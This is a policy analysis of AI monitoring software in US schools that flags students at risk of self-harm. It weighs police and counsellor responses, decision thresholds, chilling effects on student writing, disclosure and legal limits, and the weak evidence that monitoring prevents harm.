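Most of the harm from a false alarm comes from how adults respond to it. If a counsellor asks a student about a dark poem the next morning, the mistake leads to a few awkward minutes. Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students* quotes Ellen Barry's New York Times account of a police response in Fairfield County, Connecticut, where monitoring software had flagged a 17-year-old girl as at urgent risk of self-harm. Her parents missed a phone call at around midnight, and three officers rang the doorbell 15 minutes later. They found out within a few minutes that the words came from a poem she had written years earlier, but her mother called the visit "one of the worst experiences of her life".

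Barry also reported on Neosho, Missouri, where a girl had told a friend she intended to overdose on her anxiety medication. The software alerted a school official, who called the police, according to *Spying on students to prevent suicide*, a summary of the article by the Canadian research centre CIRICS. By the time her mother and an officer reached her, she had swallowed about 15 pills, and they rushed her to hospital.

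Both alerts brought police to a teenager's home at night, but the evidence behind them differed. The Neosho message, sent to a friend, included a plan and a method. A school can use details like these to decide which alerts justify a night visit and which can wait for a counsellor in the morning.

### What each response costs and gains

A talk with a counsellor does the least damage when the alert is wrong. Its main drawback is the staff time it takes. Talmage Clubbs, Neosho's director of counselling, told Barry that alerts took up about a quarter of his working hours and a third of other counsellors', according to Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?*. When the alert is right, a counsellor can assess the student and arrange care, sometimes out of hours. Tracy Clements, a former Neosho counsellor, once received an alert that a student had searched for how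 much of a medicine would kill someone. She couldn't reach the parents, so she drove to the house and saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. Clements had been sceptical of the software, and said she cried all the way home, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*.

Parents can do things that a school can't, such as locking away medication and staying with a child overnight. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is struggling. But a call home can out a student, and it can make things worse if the danger comes from a parent. *The Privacy and Equity Implications of Using Self-Harm Monitoring Technologies* (Collins, Park and colleagues, 2021) points out that parents may also not know what to do with the news. Leaving parents out can also cause problems. One mother said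 that somebody contacted the police about her son's flagged activity before anyone told her, according to LAist, a Californian news outlet.

Discipline can be a reasonable response to bullying, but it does not help a student who is thinking about suicide. A student who loses her temper when falsely accused may also be punished for her reaction, even after the school accepts that the alert was wrong. In the 2023–24 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), 29% of students at monitored schools reported that they or another student had got into trouble for how they reacted when staff confronted them.

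Police can reach a home at any hour, which matters if a student has already taken pills, but they can also frighten, arrest or injure a child who was in no danger. An involuntary psychiatric examination can protect someone who refuses help, but if the alert is wrong, it takes a healthy child away from her family. A law article, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention*, lists violent encounters with police, needless confinement and an increased risk of suicide among the dangers of acting on AI predictions.

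### Examinations in Polk County and home visits in Baltimore

The school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation under the Baker Act, or about one for every seven alerts. Lurye reported these figures, which officers gave at school board meetings. The Baker Act is a Florida law that lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others.

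The safety programme probably received only the more serious alerts. Polk has more than 100,000 students, and at Gaggle's overall rate of one alert a year for every 17 students, the district would have had more than 23,000 alerts in four years. The share of all alerts that led to an examination may therefore have been far below one in seven.

The officers' figures don't show how many of the 72 students needed an examination, and some may have been in grave danger. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. Collins and colleagues cite a study by civil rights groups that found Florida schools routinely referred children for police-initiated confinement after jokes or "ordinary sadness". The study covered referrals in general, not only those that began with software.

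Baltimore has published more about its responses. The city's schools received 786 alerts from GoGuardian's Beacon over about seven months in 2021, according to Government Technology's *Baltimore Schools Monitoring Student Laptops for Suicide Risk*.

| Response or outcome in Baltimore | Number | Per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians responded | 401 | 51 |
| School police went to a home | 12 | 1.5 |
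| Student referred to a crisis centre | 12 | 1.5 |
| Student taken to an emergency room | 9 | 1.1 |

At least two of the nine students taken to an emergency room had never received mental health care, so the alerts may have reached students nobody was helping. The figures don't show how many alerts were wrong, since a clinician might respond to an alert and find the student is fine.

School police handled alerts at night and at weekends, when psychologists and social workers were not available. A dispatcher phoned the family first and sent an officer only if nobody answered. The officer showed the parents a copy of what their child had typed, including anything she had been hiding from them, and asked to see her. The police chief, Akil Hamm, said that parents were usually grateful and that his officers did not handcuff students or demand to enter homes. They had taken a student to an emergency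 room only once, at the parents' request.

Critics objected to having police officers respond. The Real News Network's *Cops in Baltimore schools are monitoring students’ laptops* (2021) reported that the officers carried guns when off school grounds, and that the district confirmed they could start an emergency petition, a procedure for getting someone an emergency evaluation. Brittany Johnstone, a school psychologist and union official, argued that the district could have used an outside mental health service at night.

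Baltimore City Public Schools later announced that Beacon would send alerts to schools only between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on weekdays, starting in the 2024–25 school year. Staff deal with later alerts on the next school day, and the district turned Beacon off for the summer of 2024. This should prevent most unnecessary police visits at night, but a student who searches for a method of suicide at 5 p.m. on a Friday may hear from nobody until Monday. In Neosho, an officer goes to a student's home about three times a year, usually between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m. Under Baltimore's new hours, the school would have learned of the girl's overdose too late to help.

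### How often alerts lead to discipline or the police

In CDT's 2022 survey, 78% of teachers at monitored schools reported that the software had flagged students for breaking disciplinary rules. Only 54% reported that it had led to a referral to a counsellor, therapist or social worker, and 44% knew of students the police had contacted.

These figures show that discipline is widespread. People often cite them as evidence that schools use monitoring more for punishment than for help, but they don't show how many students are disciplined. A teacher who knew of one disciplinary case and 50 referrals to counsellors would count once in each figure. Teachers may also hear more about discipline, because counsellors keep their work confidential. A question about the purpose of monitoring provides better evidence. According to CDT's slides, 70% of the teachers said their school used monitoring to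 find breaches of disciplinary policy, and 47% said it used monitoring to identify mental health crises.

Reports of police contact have fallen since then.

| School year | Teachers who knew of police contact | Students who reported police contact for themselves or another student |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 44% | No comparable overall figure |
| 2022–23 | 38% | 26% |
| 2023–24 | 24% | 20% |
| 2024–25 | About a quarter | Little change or a slight fall |

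The teachers surveyed in 2022 taught grades 6 to 10, while later samples went up to grade 12. This difference probably doesn't explain the fall, because the 2023–24 survey found no notable differences between groups of teachers on this question. Police also seem to receive fewer alerts directly. In 2022, 37% of teachers at schools that monitored out of hours said the out-of-hours alerts went to police or other public safety bodies, compared with 23% in 2023–24.

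Discipline has changed less. In 2022–23, 52% of teachers knew of a student getting into trouble for something the software detected, and 49% did a year later. CDT worded this question differently from the one that produced the 78% figure, so the drop from 78% doesn't mean that discipline became rarer. For 2024–25, Laird and colleagues describe the consequences of monitoring as stable or slightly less common.

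### When the law chooses the response

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school email account when they teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Lurye reports that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that they could not speak to her until the next day. The court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, ordered a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

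Earlier that year, Tennessee had passed a law requiring anyone who learns of a threat of mass violence against a school to report it immediately to the police. The school district didn't comment on the case, so it isn't certain that this law led to the arrest. But a duty to report at once can pass the decision to the police before a principal has had time to read the whole chat, decide that the remark was a cruel joke and call the girl's mother instead.

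A principal in Tennessee could still argue that a joke isn't a threat and that the law doesn't cover it. That is risky, because officials breach a legal duty if they wrongly dismiss a threat but not if they report a joke. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye he wished the school had treated the girl's message as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". If the law covered the message, though, the school had to report it.

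Monitoring also makes these laws apply to far more speech. Teenagers have always made violent jokes that no adult heard, so schools couldn't report them. Once software sends such a joke to an official, the duty to report may apply. The vendor's reviewer may therefore be the last person free to decide that the joke is harmless, and Gaggle tells its reviewers to err on the side of caution when they are unsure.

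### The stored record

An alert can harm a student long after the school has dealt with it, because it leaves a copy of what she wrote. Reporters asked the Vancouver school district only what type of content the software flagged, but the district accidentally released almost 3,500 documents with students' names still attached. They included writing about depression, addiction, eating disorders and heartbreak, and the district apologised. Under Gaggle's new login rule, anyone with the link can still open a screenshot for the first three days.

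Old alerts can also affect how staff treat new ones. In New Franklin, a Missouri district with about 400 students, Bark has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022. Jackie Starke, the district's technology consultant, told The Pitch that some students "go up the priority list" if they set off an alert. This is sensible when the earlier alerts were right, but a student who writes horror stories, for example, may set off false ones, and each of those makes staff more likely to take the next false alert seriously.

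A school may not be able to withhold the record of an alert from a student's parents. Collins and colleagues think that the main US student privacy law would very likely require a school to let parents inspect stored monitoring data if they ask. So a counsellor who decides not to phone a hostile father can't promise the student that the father will never read the alert.

Keeping no record avoids these problems but makes it impossible to check what happened. Baltimore's school police kept no record of the alerts they handled, so nobody could later tell from their files which visits had been necessary. A district could delete the student's words once a case is closed and keep only the date, the response and whether the danger was real. Collins and colleagues recommend publishing a deletion schedule and removing sensitive material as soon as the law allows. They cite Montgomery County, Maryland,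 which in 2019 adopted a policy of deleting some student data, such as search histories, every year.

### How the response changes the right threshold

Suppose that *p* is the probability that a student is in danger, *B* is the benefit of a response if she is, and *C* is its cost if she isn't. The response is worth making when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

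Suppose, using invented values, that reaching a student in danger is worth 100 points. If the student is fine, a short talk with a counsellor subtracts 0.2 points, a call to her parents 5, a police visit at night 20 and an involuntary examination 100. The talk is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.2%, the call if it is above about 5%, the police visit 17% and the examination 50%.

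The next table applies these values to the invented district of 10,000 students. The low threshold misses 3 of the 100 students at acute risk and wrongly flags 1,980 others; the middle threshold misses 10 and wrongly flags 495; and the high threshold misses 40 and wrongly flags 99. Each total is 100 points for every student missed plus the points for the false alarms, assuming the school responds to every flag in the same way.

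| Response to every flag | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold | No monitoring | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk with a counsellor | 696 | 1,099 | 4,020 | 10,000 | Low threshold |
| Call to parents | 10,200 | 3,475 | 4,495 | 10,000 | Middle threshold |
| Police visit at night | 39,900 | 10,900 | 5,980 | 10,000 | High threshold |
| Involuntary examination | 198,300 | 50,500 | 13,900 | 10,000 | No monitoring |

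The software makes the same errors in every row, but the best threshold differs, so a vendor can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing what a school will do with the alerts. If a district switches from sending counsellors to sending police, it should also raise the threshold.

The results depend on the invented point values. The low threshold is best only if a false alarm loses less than about 0.5 points, and overworked counsellors could easily push the loss above that. The high threshold becomes better than the middle one when the loss reaches about 7.6 points. The example also favours the harsher responses, because it assumes that each helps a student in danger as much as a counsellor would and does her no harm. If a police visit were only half as helpful, the chance of danger would have to be about 29% to justify it.

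School officials weigh the decision differently, because they may be blamed for a missed case, while most of the harm from a false alarm falls on the student. In the Connecticut case, a guidance counsellor told the girl's mother that she felt she had no choice but to call the police, and that she could not have forgiven herself if the girl had come to harm. Clubbs gave a similar reason for leaving Neosho's software on over the summer, saying "somebody can die". *Automated Student Monitoring and Equal Access to Public Education*, a law article, notes that monitoring gives officials an "accountability defense" when threats go undetected. An official who gives almost no weight to the harm of a false alarm will escalate even when the student is very unlikely to be in danger. A rule that protects reasonable, documented decisions would help a counsellor who waits until morning as much as it would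 help a vendor's reviewer.

### A graded response

When a flag rests on weak evidence, a school can respond gently and require more evidence before it does anything that could cause serious harm.

Suppose the district uses the middle threshold, and that students in danger get help only if the school tells their parents. Calling the parents of all 585 flagged students gives a total of 3,475 points. Instead, a counsellor could talk to each student first and call the parents only if they conclude that the student is in danger. If the counsellor recognises 80 of the 90 students in danger and wrongly judges 10 of the other 495 to be in danger, the total falls to about 2,150 points. The school makes 485 fewer unnecessary calls, but 10 more students in danger get no help. Whether this is better depends on how much harm a call does, and a district with skilled counsellors would miss fewer students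 in danger.

For alerts about suicide and self-harm, a graded plan could look like this.

| What staff know | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The text is harmless in context | The person reviewing the alert | Close the case and delete the text |
| The student seems distressed but has no plan | A counsellor or school psychologist | Talk to the student privately that day or the next school day |
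| The talk confirms a real risk | The same clinician | Involve the parents, unless home is unsafe, and arrange care |
| The student seems to have an immediate plan and is at home | A trained person on call | Phone the family, then send a mobile mental health team |
| Life seems to be in immediate danger and nobody else can get there in time | Ambulance or police | Go to the home and treat the visit as a medical emergency |
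| The student is in danger and refuses all help | A clinician who has seen the student | Consider an involuntary examination |

The plan leaves out discipline because a student who expects punishment has good reason to hide that she needs help. Threats against other people need a separate plan, with earlier police involvement where the law requires it.

This plan follows much of the guidance by Collins and colleagues, published by the Future of Privacy Forum. They recommend that schools employ mental health professionals and write a response plan before they buy the software. Amelia Vance, who co-wrote the guidance, told Education Week that schools without "robust mental-health resources" shouldn't use self-harm monitoring at all. The guidance also advises schools to limit what they share with police, to set rules for alerts that turn out to be harmless, and to let students and parents see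 and dispute the information behind a flag.

Collins and colleagues advise districts to make sure that a vendor can't declare an emergency and give information to the police without the school's involvement, but Gaggle contacts the police itself in an emergency if it can't reach the school. Banning such calls would protect students from mistakes by vendor staff who don't know them, but it could leave a suicidal student without help because a principal was asleep. A district could keep a trained person on call every night, or agree with the vendor in advance on exactly when it may call the police.

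Clinicians and suicide researchers tend to be more favourable to monitoring, but they also stress what happens after an alert. Christine Moutier, chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, supported early detection in the foundation's *GoGuardian Launches New Suicide Prevention Technology Allowing Schools to Help At-Risk Students*, although this was a product launch announcement. Sharon Hoover, a professor of child psychiatry who co-directs a national centre for school mental health, told Government Technology that the technology had some potential to protect students but needed guardrails. Holly Wilcox, a suicide researcher at Johns Hopkins, wanted to find out whether flagged students in Baltimore got the help they needed and who would follow up on their care.

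Families' preferences also support sending alerts to counsellors first. In CDT's 2022 survey, 76% of parents and 68% of students were comfortable with school counsellors reviewing what the software found, compared with 57% and 50% for police. Support was lowest for the vendor's staff, at 42% and 35%. At Gaggle, those staff see flagged writing before anyone at the school does.

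## How people change what they write when watched

When students know that adults may read what they type, some never type the worrying sentence or the embarrassing search. Others type it somewhere else, such as on their own phone. A few write on the monitored account because they want an adult to notice. The first two responses look the same in a school's records because both leave nothing to flag, but they affect the student differently, since a girl who looks up a crisis line on her own phone still gets the number.

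### Silence, workarounds and a call for help

The school district in Owasso, Oklahoma, had used Gaggle since 2016, but Tim Reiland, a father of two teenagers there, didn't know about it for years. His daughter Zoe stopped Googling anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period, only after she found out about the software. She didn't want to end up in the school office explaining herself. "I was too scared to be curious," she told Bryan and Lurye. Avoiding these searches probably made no difference to the district's search for students in danger, but she lost a source of health information.

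A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, who receives three or four alerts a month told the same reporters that Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students find a workaround once they know it is flagging them. If that is common, the software is most likely to miss students it has already flagged.

The opposite happened in Highline, a district near Seattle. A middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking used the monitored account to communicate with staff, knowing that a staff member was reading. Susan Enfield, the former superintendent, called it "that student's way of asking for help". Enfield was an enthusiastic customer of Gaggle, and Keierleber reported that the company had named her as a reference in its letter to Congress. Someone under another person's control might find it safer to type into a school document than to contact an adult openly,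 for example by emailing a counsellor, so this could be a benefit of monitoring that a better counselling service wouldn't fully replace.

Writing to be noticed works only if somebody answers. If the classifier misses the message, the student hears nothing and may conclude that an adult read it and didn't care.

### What students report about themselves

When people hold back lawful speech or searches because they know someone is watching, researchers call this a chilling effect. For schools, campaigners usually quote figures from CDT's *Student Activity Monitoring Software* (2021), an online survey of 420 high school students. CDT asked the main question again in 2022.

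| | Monitored schools, 2021 | Not monitored or unsure, 2021 | Monitored schools, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 319 | 101 | 348 |
| Hold back their true thoughts because they know of online monitoring | 58% | 36% | 48% |
| More careful about what they search for online | 80% | 66% | 78% |

News reports usually give only the 58% and the 80%, with no comparison group. The middle column provides one, though it is weak. Of the students who thought their school didn't monitor them, or who weren't sure, 36% still agreed that they held back because they knew of monitoring. They may have been thinking of monitoring by their parents, technology companies or the government. If 36% is a fair baseline, school monitoring accounts for about 22 percentage points of the 58%, but the samples are small and the true gap could be anywhere from 11 to 33 points.

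Students who are unsure whether their school monitors them may not be a fair baseline. Many of them probably did attend monitored schools, which would make the gap between them and students who knew they were monitored too small. Students who notice monitoring may also be warier to begin with, which would make the gap too large.

These findings all come from students' own reports, and CDT didn't check whether anyone wrote or searched differently. Being "more careful" about searches could also mean no longer looking for pornography in class, which most schools would count as a success.

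The fall from 58% to 48% in a year is larger than chance would normally produce, so "about half" is now more accurate than "more than half". In the 2022 wave, CDT found that students with learning differences were more likely to hold back than others (60% versus 45%), and boys more likely than girls (56% versus 42%). Two-thirds of teachers thought students who know about monitoring are less likely to visit websites that might help them, for example with their mental health.

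Laird and colleagues' monitoring results for 2024–25 include no question on self-censorship, so the 2022 figures seem to be the latest. Students' general comfort with monitoring fell from 63% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and 49% in 2024. Prothero (2023), in *Monitoring or Blocking What Students Do Online Poses All Kinds of Problems*, reports the 52% as the share of students who thought the benefits were worth the risks, but CDT had asked how comfortable they were.

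There is less evidence on students who move elsewhere to avoid monitoring. According to CDT's *Off Task* (2023), 41% of students used workarounds to stop their school from monitoring them or blocking content. The figure was 55% among students with a disability plan and 29% among others. A year later, 62% reported getting around their school's filters, but CDT had changed the question and no longer asked about monitoring. Neither year's figures distinguish students who want to play blocked games from those who want to hide that they are cutting themselves.

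### Searches before and after the Snowden leaks

Better evidence comes from June 2013, when millions of people learned at about the same time that someone might be watching them. Newspapers had begun publishing documents about the US National Security Agency's surveillance of the internet, leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. The surveillance was not new, so any sudden change in behaviour would have come from people finding out about it.

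Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014) compared Google search volumes in 11 countries before and after the Snowden leaks, using 282 terms that independent raters had judged for sensitivity. Searches fell by roughly 10% for the terms raters thought most likely to get someone into trouble with the government. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* mentions criticism that the drop was only about 5% and short-lived.

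The study also covered personally sensitive terms such as "gender reassignment", which are closer to what students worry about. According to Priceonomics, Americans did not search for these terms less often after the leaks, although people in other countries did. The American result is only slightly reassuring for schools, because a student may have to discuss such a search with the principal, while an American adult had little reason to think an intelligence agency would care about it.

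In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney studied visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. Penney chose articles that matched terrorism-related keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The data covered 32 months and more than 81 million page views. Average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards.

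Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, because a simple before-and-after average can't distinguish a sudden change from a decline already under way. The gap between the lines showed an immediate drop of about a third of the previous month's views.

Views were extreme in two months because fighting in Gaza sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas. It had 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in a typical month. Without that article, the immediate drop was still 24%, but the long-term result changed much more. With the article included, views kept rising slowly after the drop. Without it, they went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month. The evidence for a sudden effect is therefore fairly robust, but the evidence for a lasting one depends on whether the Hamas article is included.

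The study has other weaknesses. A true control group was impossible because the news reached everyone at once, so Penney used other Wikipedia articles for comparison. The data count page views, not people, and don't show where readers lived. Strategic Study India (2016), a blog that reposted a news article on the study, puts the American share of English Wikipedia traffic at 43%. The Boston Marathon bombing, less than two months before the leaks, may have raised interest in terrorism, which would make the later drop look bigger than it was.

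Penney also asked 415 online workers how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), the average answer was 2.62, slightly on the unlikely side. People may change their behaviour even when, on average, they don't expect to, or the drop may have had other causes.

Schools could use the same method. A district about to tell families about its monitoring could count district-wide visits to health and crisis pages before and after the announcement, without identifying anyone. Telling some schools a few months before others would give a better comparison. No district seems to have published one.

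### What a promise of confidentiality changes

Teenagers may also avoid telling doctors about drugs, sex or suicidal thoughts if they expect their parents to hear about it. Ford, Millstein and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care* (1997). They played recordings of a medical appointment to 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Some students heard the doctor promise complete confidentiality, some heard a promise with exceptions, and the rest heard no mention of confidentiality.

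Among students who heard no promise, 39% were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 46.5% of those who heard either kind of promise. Hearing a promise had a larger effect on whether students would come back.

| What the doctor promised | Willing to see the doctor again |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Confidentiality with exceptions | 62% |
| Complete confidentiality | 72% |

The students were randomly assigned to recordings, so the promises very probably caused these differences. But the students were imagining an appointment, and they may not tell a real doctor what they said they would. The trial also tested the effect of adding a promise of privacy to a conversation, whereas monitoring removes privacy from documents and searches. Still, disclosure rose by only 7.5 percentage points, which is a reason not to assume that half of students would open up if monitoring ended.

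The result for promises with exceptions matters most for schools, because no school can honestly promise complete secrecy to a student in danger. Telling students about the exceptions discouraged some of them compared with promising complete secrecy, but it worked better than saying nothing.

### The loss that a school's records cannot show

Suppose the software has recall *r*, and a share *s* of the students at risk stop writing about their problems on the monitored account. The software can only flag what students type there, so the share of all students at risk whom it finds is:

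*r* × (1 − *s*)

If recall is 90% and 40% of students leave, the software finds 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of those at acute risk. In the invented district with 100 such students, that means 54 instead of 90.

An audit could easily miss this. Trained readers who check a random sample of unflagged messages to estimate missed cases can find messages that the classifier overlooked, but not messages that nobody wrote. The audit's recall estimate would still be 90%, which would be accurate for the messages on the account.

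The alert count changes in a misleading way. Correct flags fall from 90 to 54, so the district may conclude that its students are doing better. If the 495 false alarms stay the same, precision falls from 15% to about 10%, and the district may blame the classifier.

Some students stay on the account but write more vaguely. Suppose 60% of at-risk students stay, and vaguer writing cuts recall among them from 90% to 70%. The software then finds 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of all at-risk students. An audit can detect the loss from vaguer writing if its readers understand the slang and hints.

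Students who write in order to be noticed have the opposite effect. If *n* is the share of at-risk students who do this and would otherwise have written nothing, the formula becomes *r* × (1 − *s* + *n*). With *n* at 5%, the 54% rises to 58.5%. The loss is fully offset only if monitoring prompts as many students to write as it deters.

Nobody knows the true value of *s*. The 48% from the 2022 survey is the wrong figure to use, because a student who keeps some opinions to herself may still write about suicide in a crisis. Using the 22-point gap from 2021 would give 70%, but that figure describes students in general, and those at risk may behave differently. A school could get a rough estimate by having a counsellor ask students who have been through a crisis, once they are safe, whether they wrote or searched about it at the time, where, and whether monitoring affected that choice. The estimate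 would still miss students who never told anyone.

### Hours and devices

The number of students who hold back probably depends on how much the school monitors. In 2022, CDT asked parents and students how comfortable they would be with different monitoring arrangements.

| Comfortable with monitoring of | Parents | Students |
|---|---|---|
| School devices, during school hours | 77% | 71% |
| School devices, all the time | 53% | 30% |
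| Personal devices, during school hours | 70% | 54% |
| Personal devices, all the time | 42% | 29% |

Students cared more about when they were monitored than about who owned the device. Extending monitoring of school devices beyond school hours cut their comfort by 41 points, while extending it to personal devices during the school day cut it by 17. Yet for 2024–25, Laird and colleagues report that 39% of teachers at monitored schools knew of monitoring outside school hours. One district administrator, quoted in CDT's *Sustained Surveillance* (2021), said web traffic on school devices went through the filter around the clock with "no limitation on that".

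Shorter monitoring hours might keep more students using their school accounts, but the software would also scan less of what they write. Suppose that 40% of students at risk leave under constant monitoring and only 10% leave when monitoring stops at the end of the school day. Shorter hours would then identify more students in danger only if at least two-thirds of those who stay write something worrying during the school day. That seems unlikely, because three-quarters of the Minneapolis incidents came in at other times, though mostly during the pandemic. A district that limits its hours will therefore probably find fewer students in danger, and its best reasons for the limit are privacy and the lack of trained staff at night. In 2022, 77% of teachers at monitored schools thought their school handled alerts effectively during school hours, and 60% thought so for later alerts.

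A student who switches to her own phone may still be monitored. In CDT's 2023 survey, 28% of teachers reported that their school monitored personal devices connected to the school's internet, and 27% reported that it monitored personal devices logged in to a school account. In the same survey, 70% of students had charged a phone by plugging it into a school device, and about half of those reported that photos, chats or other data had automatically started copying to the school device. Schools could at least tell students that their phones may not be private.

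### What schools tell families

Schools usually disclose monitoring in a form that families sign when a child receives a laptop. In 2022, 83% of parents and 78% of students with a school device remembered signing one. Of those, only 47% of parents and 39% of students remembered that it explained how the school would track students online. Katy Pearce, a professor who studies technology in authoritarian states, told Bryan and Lurye that she didn't remember reading about the monitoring product Securly when she signed Seattle's form for her son. In the 2024–25 survey, 87% of students knew their school monitored them, but only half of parents knew.

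Students who don't know they are being monitored have no reason to hold back, which gives a school that wants to find students in danger a reason to keep monitoring secret. Megan Waskiewicz, the former Gaggle moderator, told Keierleber that during the pandemic students without a computer at home used school devices for private chats with friends, and she wondered whether they realised that others could read them. But secrecy is hard to maintain, because the first student a counsellor calls in over a private message will tell her friends, and they will learn about the monitoring in the way most likely to make them distrust the school.

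CDT advises districts to tell families what data the software collects, how the school uses it and who else receives it, rather than only stating that users have "no reasonable expectation of privacy". The confidentiality trial suggests adding the exceptions that matter most to a student, such as when the school would call her parents or the police. This could reduce *s*, because a student who thinks the principal sees every search would learn that nobody sees most of them. It could also raise *s* by reminding students who had forgotten about the monitoring. A district could test its wording on a few classes before sending it to everyone.

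### Opting out and legal limits

Most parents want a choice about school monitoring. In 2023, 38% told CDT that schools should monitor and filter by default but let parents opt out, and 19% wanted schools to ask for consent first. Another 30% thought notifying families was enough, without offering a choice. CDT (2023) also interviewed parents about the harm monitoring had done. These parents wanted monitoring to cover less, and they wanted a larger part in responding to alerts.

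An opt-out would have let Tim Reiland protect his daughter's privacy, but an abusive parent could use it to hide a child's messages from the school. It also gives the choice to the parent, although the student decides what to type. A district could require both the parent and the student to agree when the student is older, or let families opt out of monitoring at night but not during lessons.

Many districts believe that federal law leaves them little choice about monitoring, according to research described by THE Journal. But the Children's Internet Protection Act doesn't define the monitoring it requires, and CDT argues that it may not require extensive data collection. A teacher walking around the classroom might be enough. Congress also specified that the Act doesn't require schools to track an identifiable person's internet use. In 2021 the American Civil Liberties Union and other organisations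 asked Congress or the Federal Communications Commission to clarify that the Act doesn't require constant surveillance.

Some states have set limits. California requires a district to notify families and hear public comment before it starts a programme to collect information from students' social media, but this requirement doesn't cover school accounts. Minnesota went further in 2022 with a law that generally forbids schools and their vendors to monitor what students type or browse on school-issued devices. The exceptions include teaching, if the school gives notice in advance, and responding to an imminent threat to life or safety. A school that uses the safety exception normally has to notify the family within 72 hours. Constant scanning doesn't fit that exception well, because it starts before anyone knows of a threat. But the law also allows monitoring that is necessary to comply with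 other laws or to take part in federal funding programmes, so what a district may monitor depends heavily on how it reads the federal Act. Hurkadli and Stewart argue in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* that policy has not kept up with surveillance in classrooms.

### Should a school device be a private space?

Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, thinks students should do their private exploring off the school's systems. He told Bryan and Lurye that the school will be liable if a student makes a threat on its system, and that free expression "really can't happen on the school system's computers". Many students accept monitoring of school devices. In 2022 only 29% agreed that it was unfair for schools to monitor the devices they provide, but in 2021, 72% thought it unfair for schools to monitor students' own devices during the school day.

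Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher at RAND, worries that constant surveillance leaves teenagers without "a space to make mistakes" or to go through hard feelings before adults step in. This matters most for students whose only computer belongs to the school, because they may have nowhere unmonitored to write. Students in Lawrence, Kansas, have challenged such surveillance in court.

Patterson's position is reasonable for an employer's computer, and it would be reasonable for a school's if the school only wanted to keep students on task. It is harder to reconcile with what Gaggle sells, because the alerts that schools value most come from diaries, late-night searches and messages to friends, which he thinks students should keep off school computers. If students took his advice, *s* would approach 100% and the software would find almost nobody.

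Privacy advocates also have to accept that some students in danger do write about it on school accounts, and that some of them will get no help if the school stops looking. A district could reduce that harm by giving students a way to ask for help that doesn't depend on surveillance, such as a button on every school laptop that messages a counsellor. It could also exclude visits to crisis lines and health sites from monitoring and tell students so. The district would then miss some warning signs, but a student like Zoe Reiland could look up her question.

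## Testing whether monitoring prevents harm

To find out whether monitoring prevents harm overall, researchers have to compare students in monitored schools with similar students in unmonitored schools. When staff reach a student who has already swallowed pills, they have good reason to think the alert helped, but such cases alone don't show the overall effect. Accurate alerts may prevent nothing if the school already knew about the student or has no help to offer. Monitoring can also do harm, for instance when a police visit terrifies a child who was in no danger, and vendors don't subtract those cases from their successes.

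### RAND's review and the accounts of rescues

The broadest independent study is *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2023), which the American research organisation RAND released in December of that year. The researchers reviewed the existing evidence and interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others, and called their work a preliminary examination. According to an Associated Press summary in The Independent, they found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and no independent study has shown that monitoring lowers suicide rates or reduces violence.

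In the interviews, school staff and health care providers described cases in which software had identified a student at imminent risk whom the school's other programmes would probably have missed, according to *New research explores the use of AI tools in identifying students in crisis*, a summary by the California School Boards Association. The researchers wrote that alerts "might provide new information that can allow proactive response and save lives", as quoted by K-12 Dive.

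These accounts are good evidence that monitoring sometimes helps, but they can't show how often. Nobody knows which of the students would have died without the alert. A friend might have told an adult, or the student might have survived.

Several of the RAND researchers wrote in Time that no study had checked whether students flagged by these programs were really at risk, or looked for at-risk students the programs had missed. Nor had anyone documented whether flagged students received care or had a violent encounter with the police. Bloom and colleagues have since measured missed messages, but with a word list and a general-purpose language model rather than a product that schools buy. In January 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Monitoring software for suicide risk in schools* still concluded that there was too little data to know how well the tools identify students at risk.

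### The study of Bark's alerts

One peer-reviewed study, *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021), did use data from a vendor, the monitoring company Bark. It examined whether students' online activity differed before Bark issued a severe suicide alert about them. Some of the researchers worked for Bark and others for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

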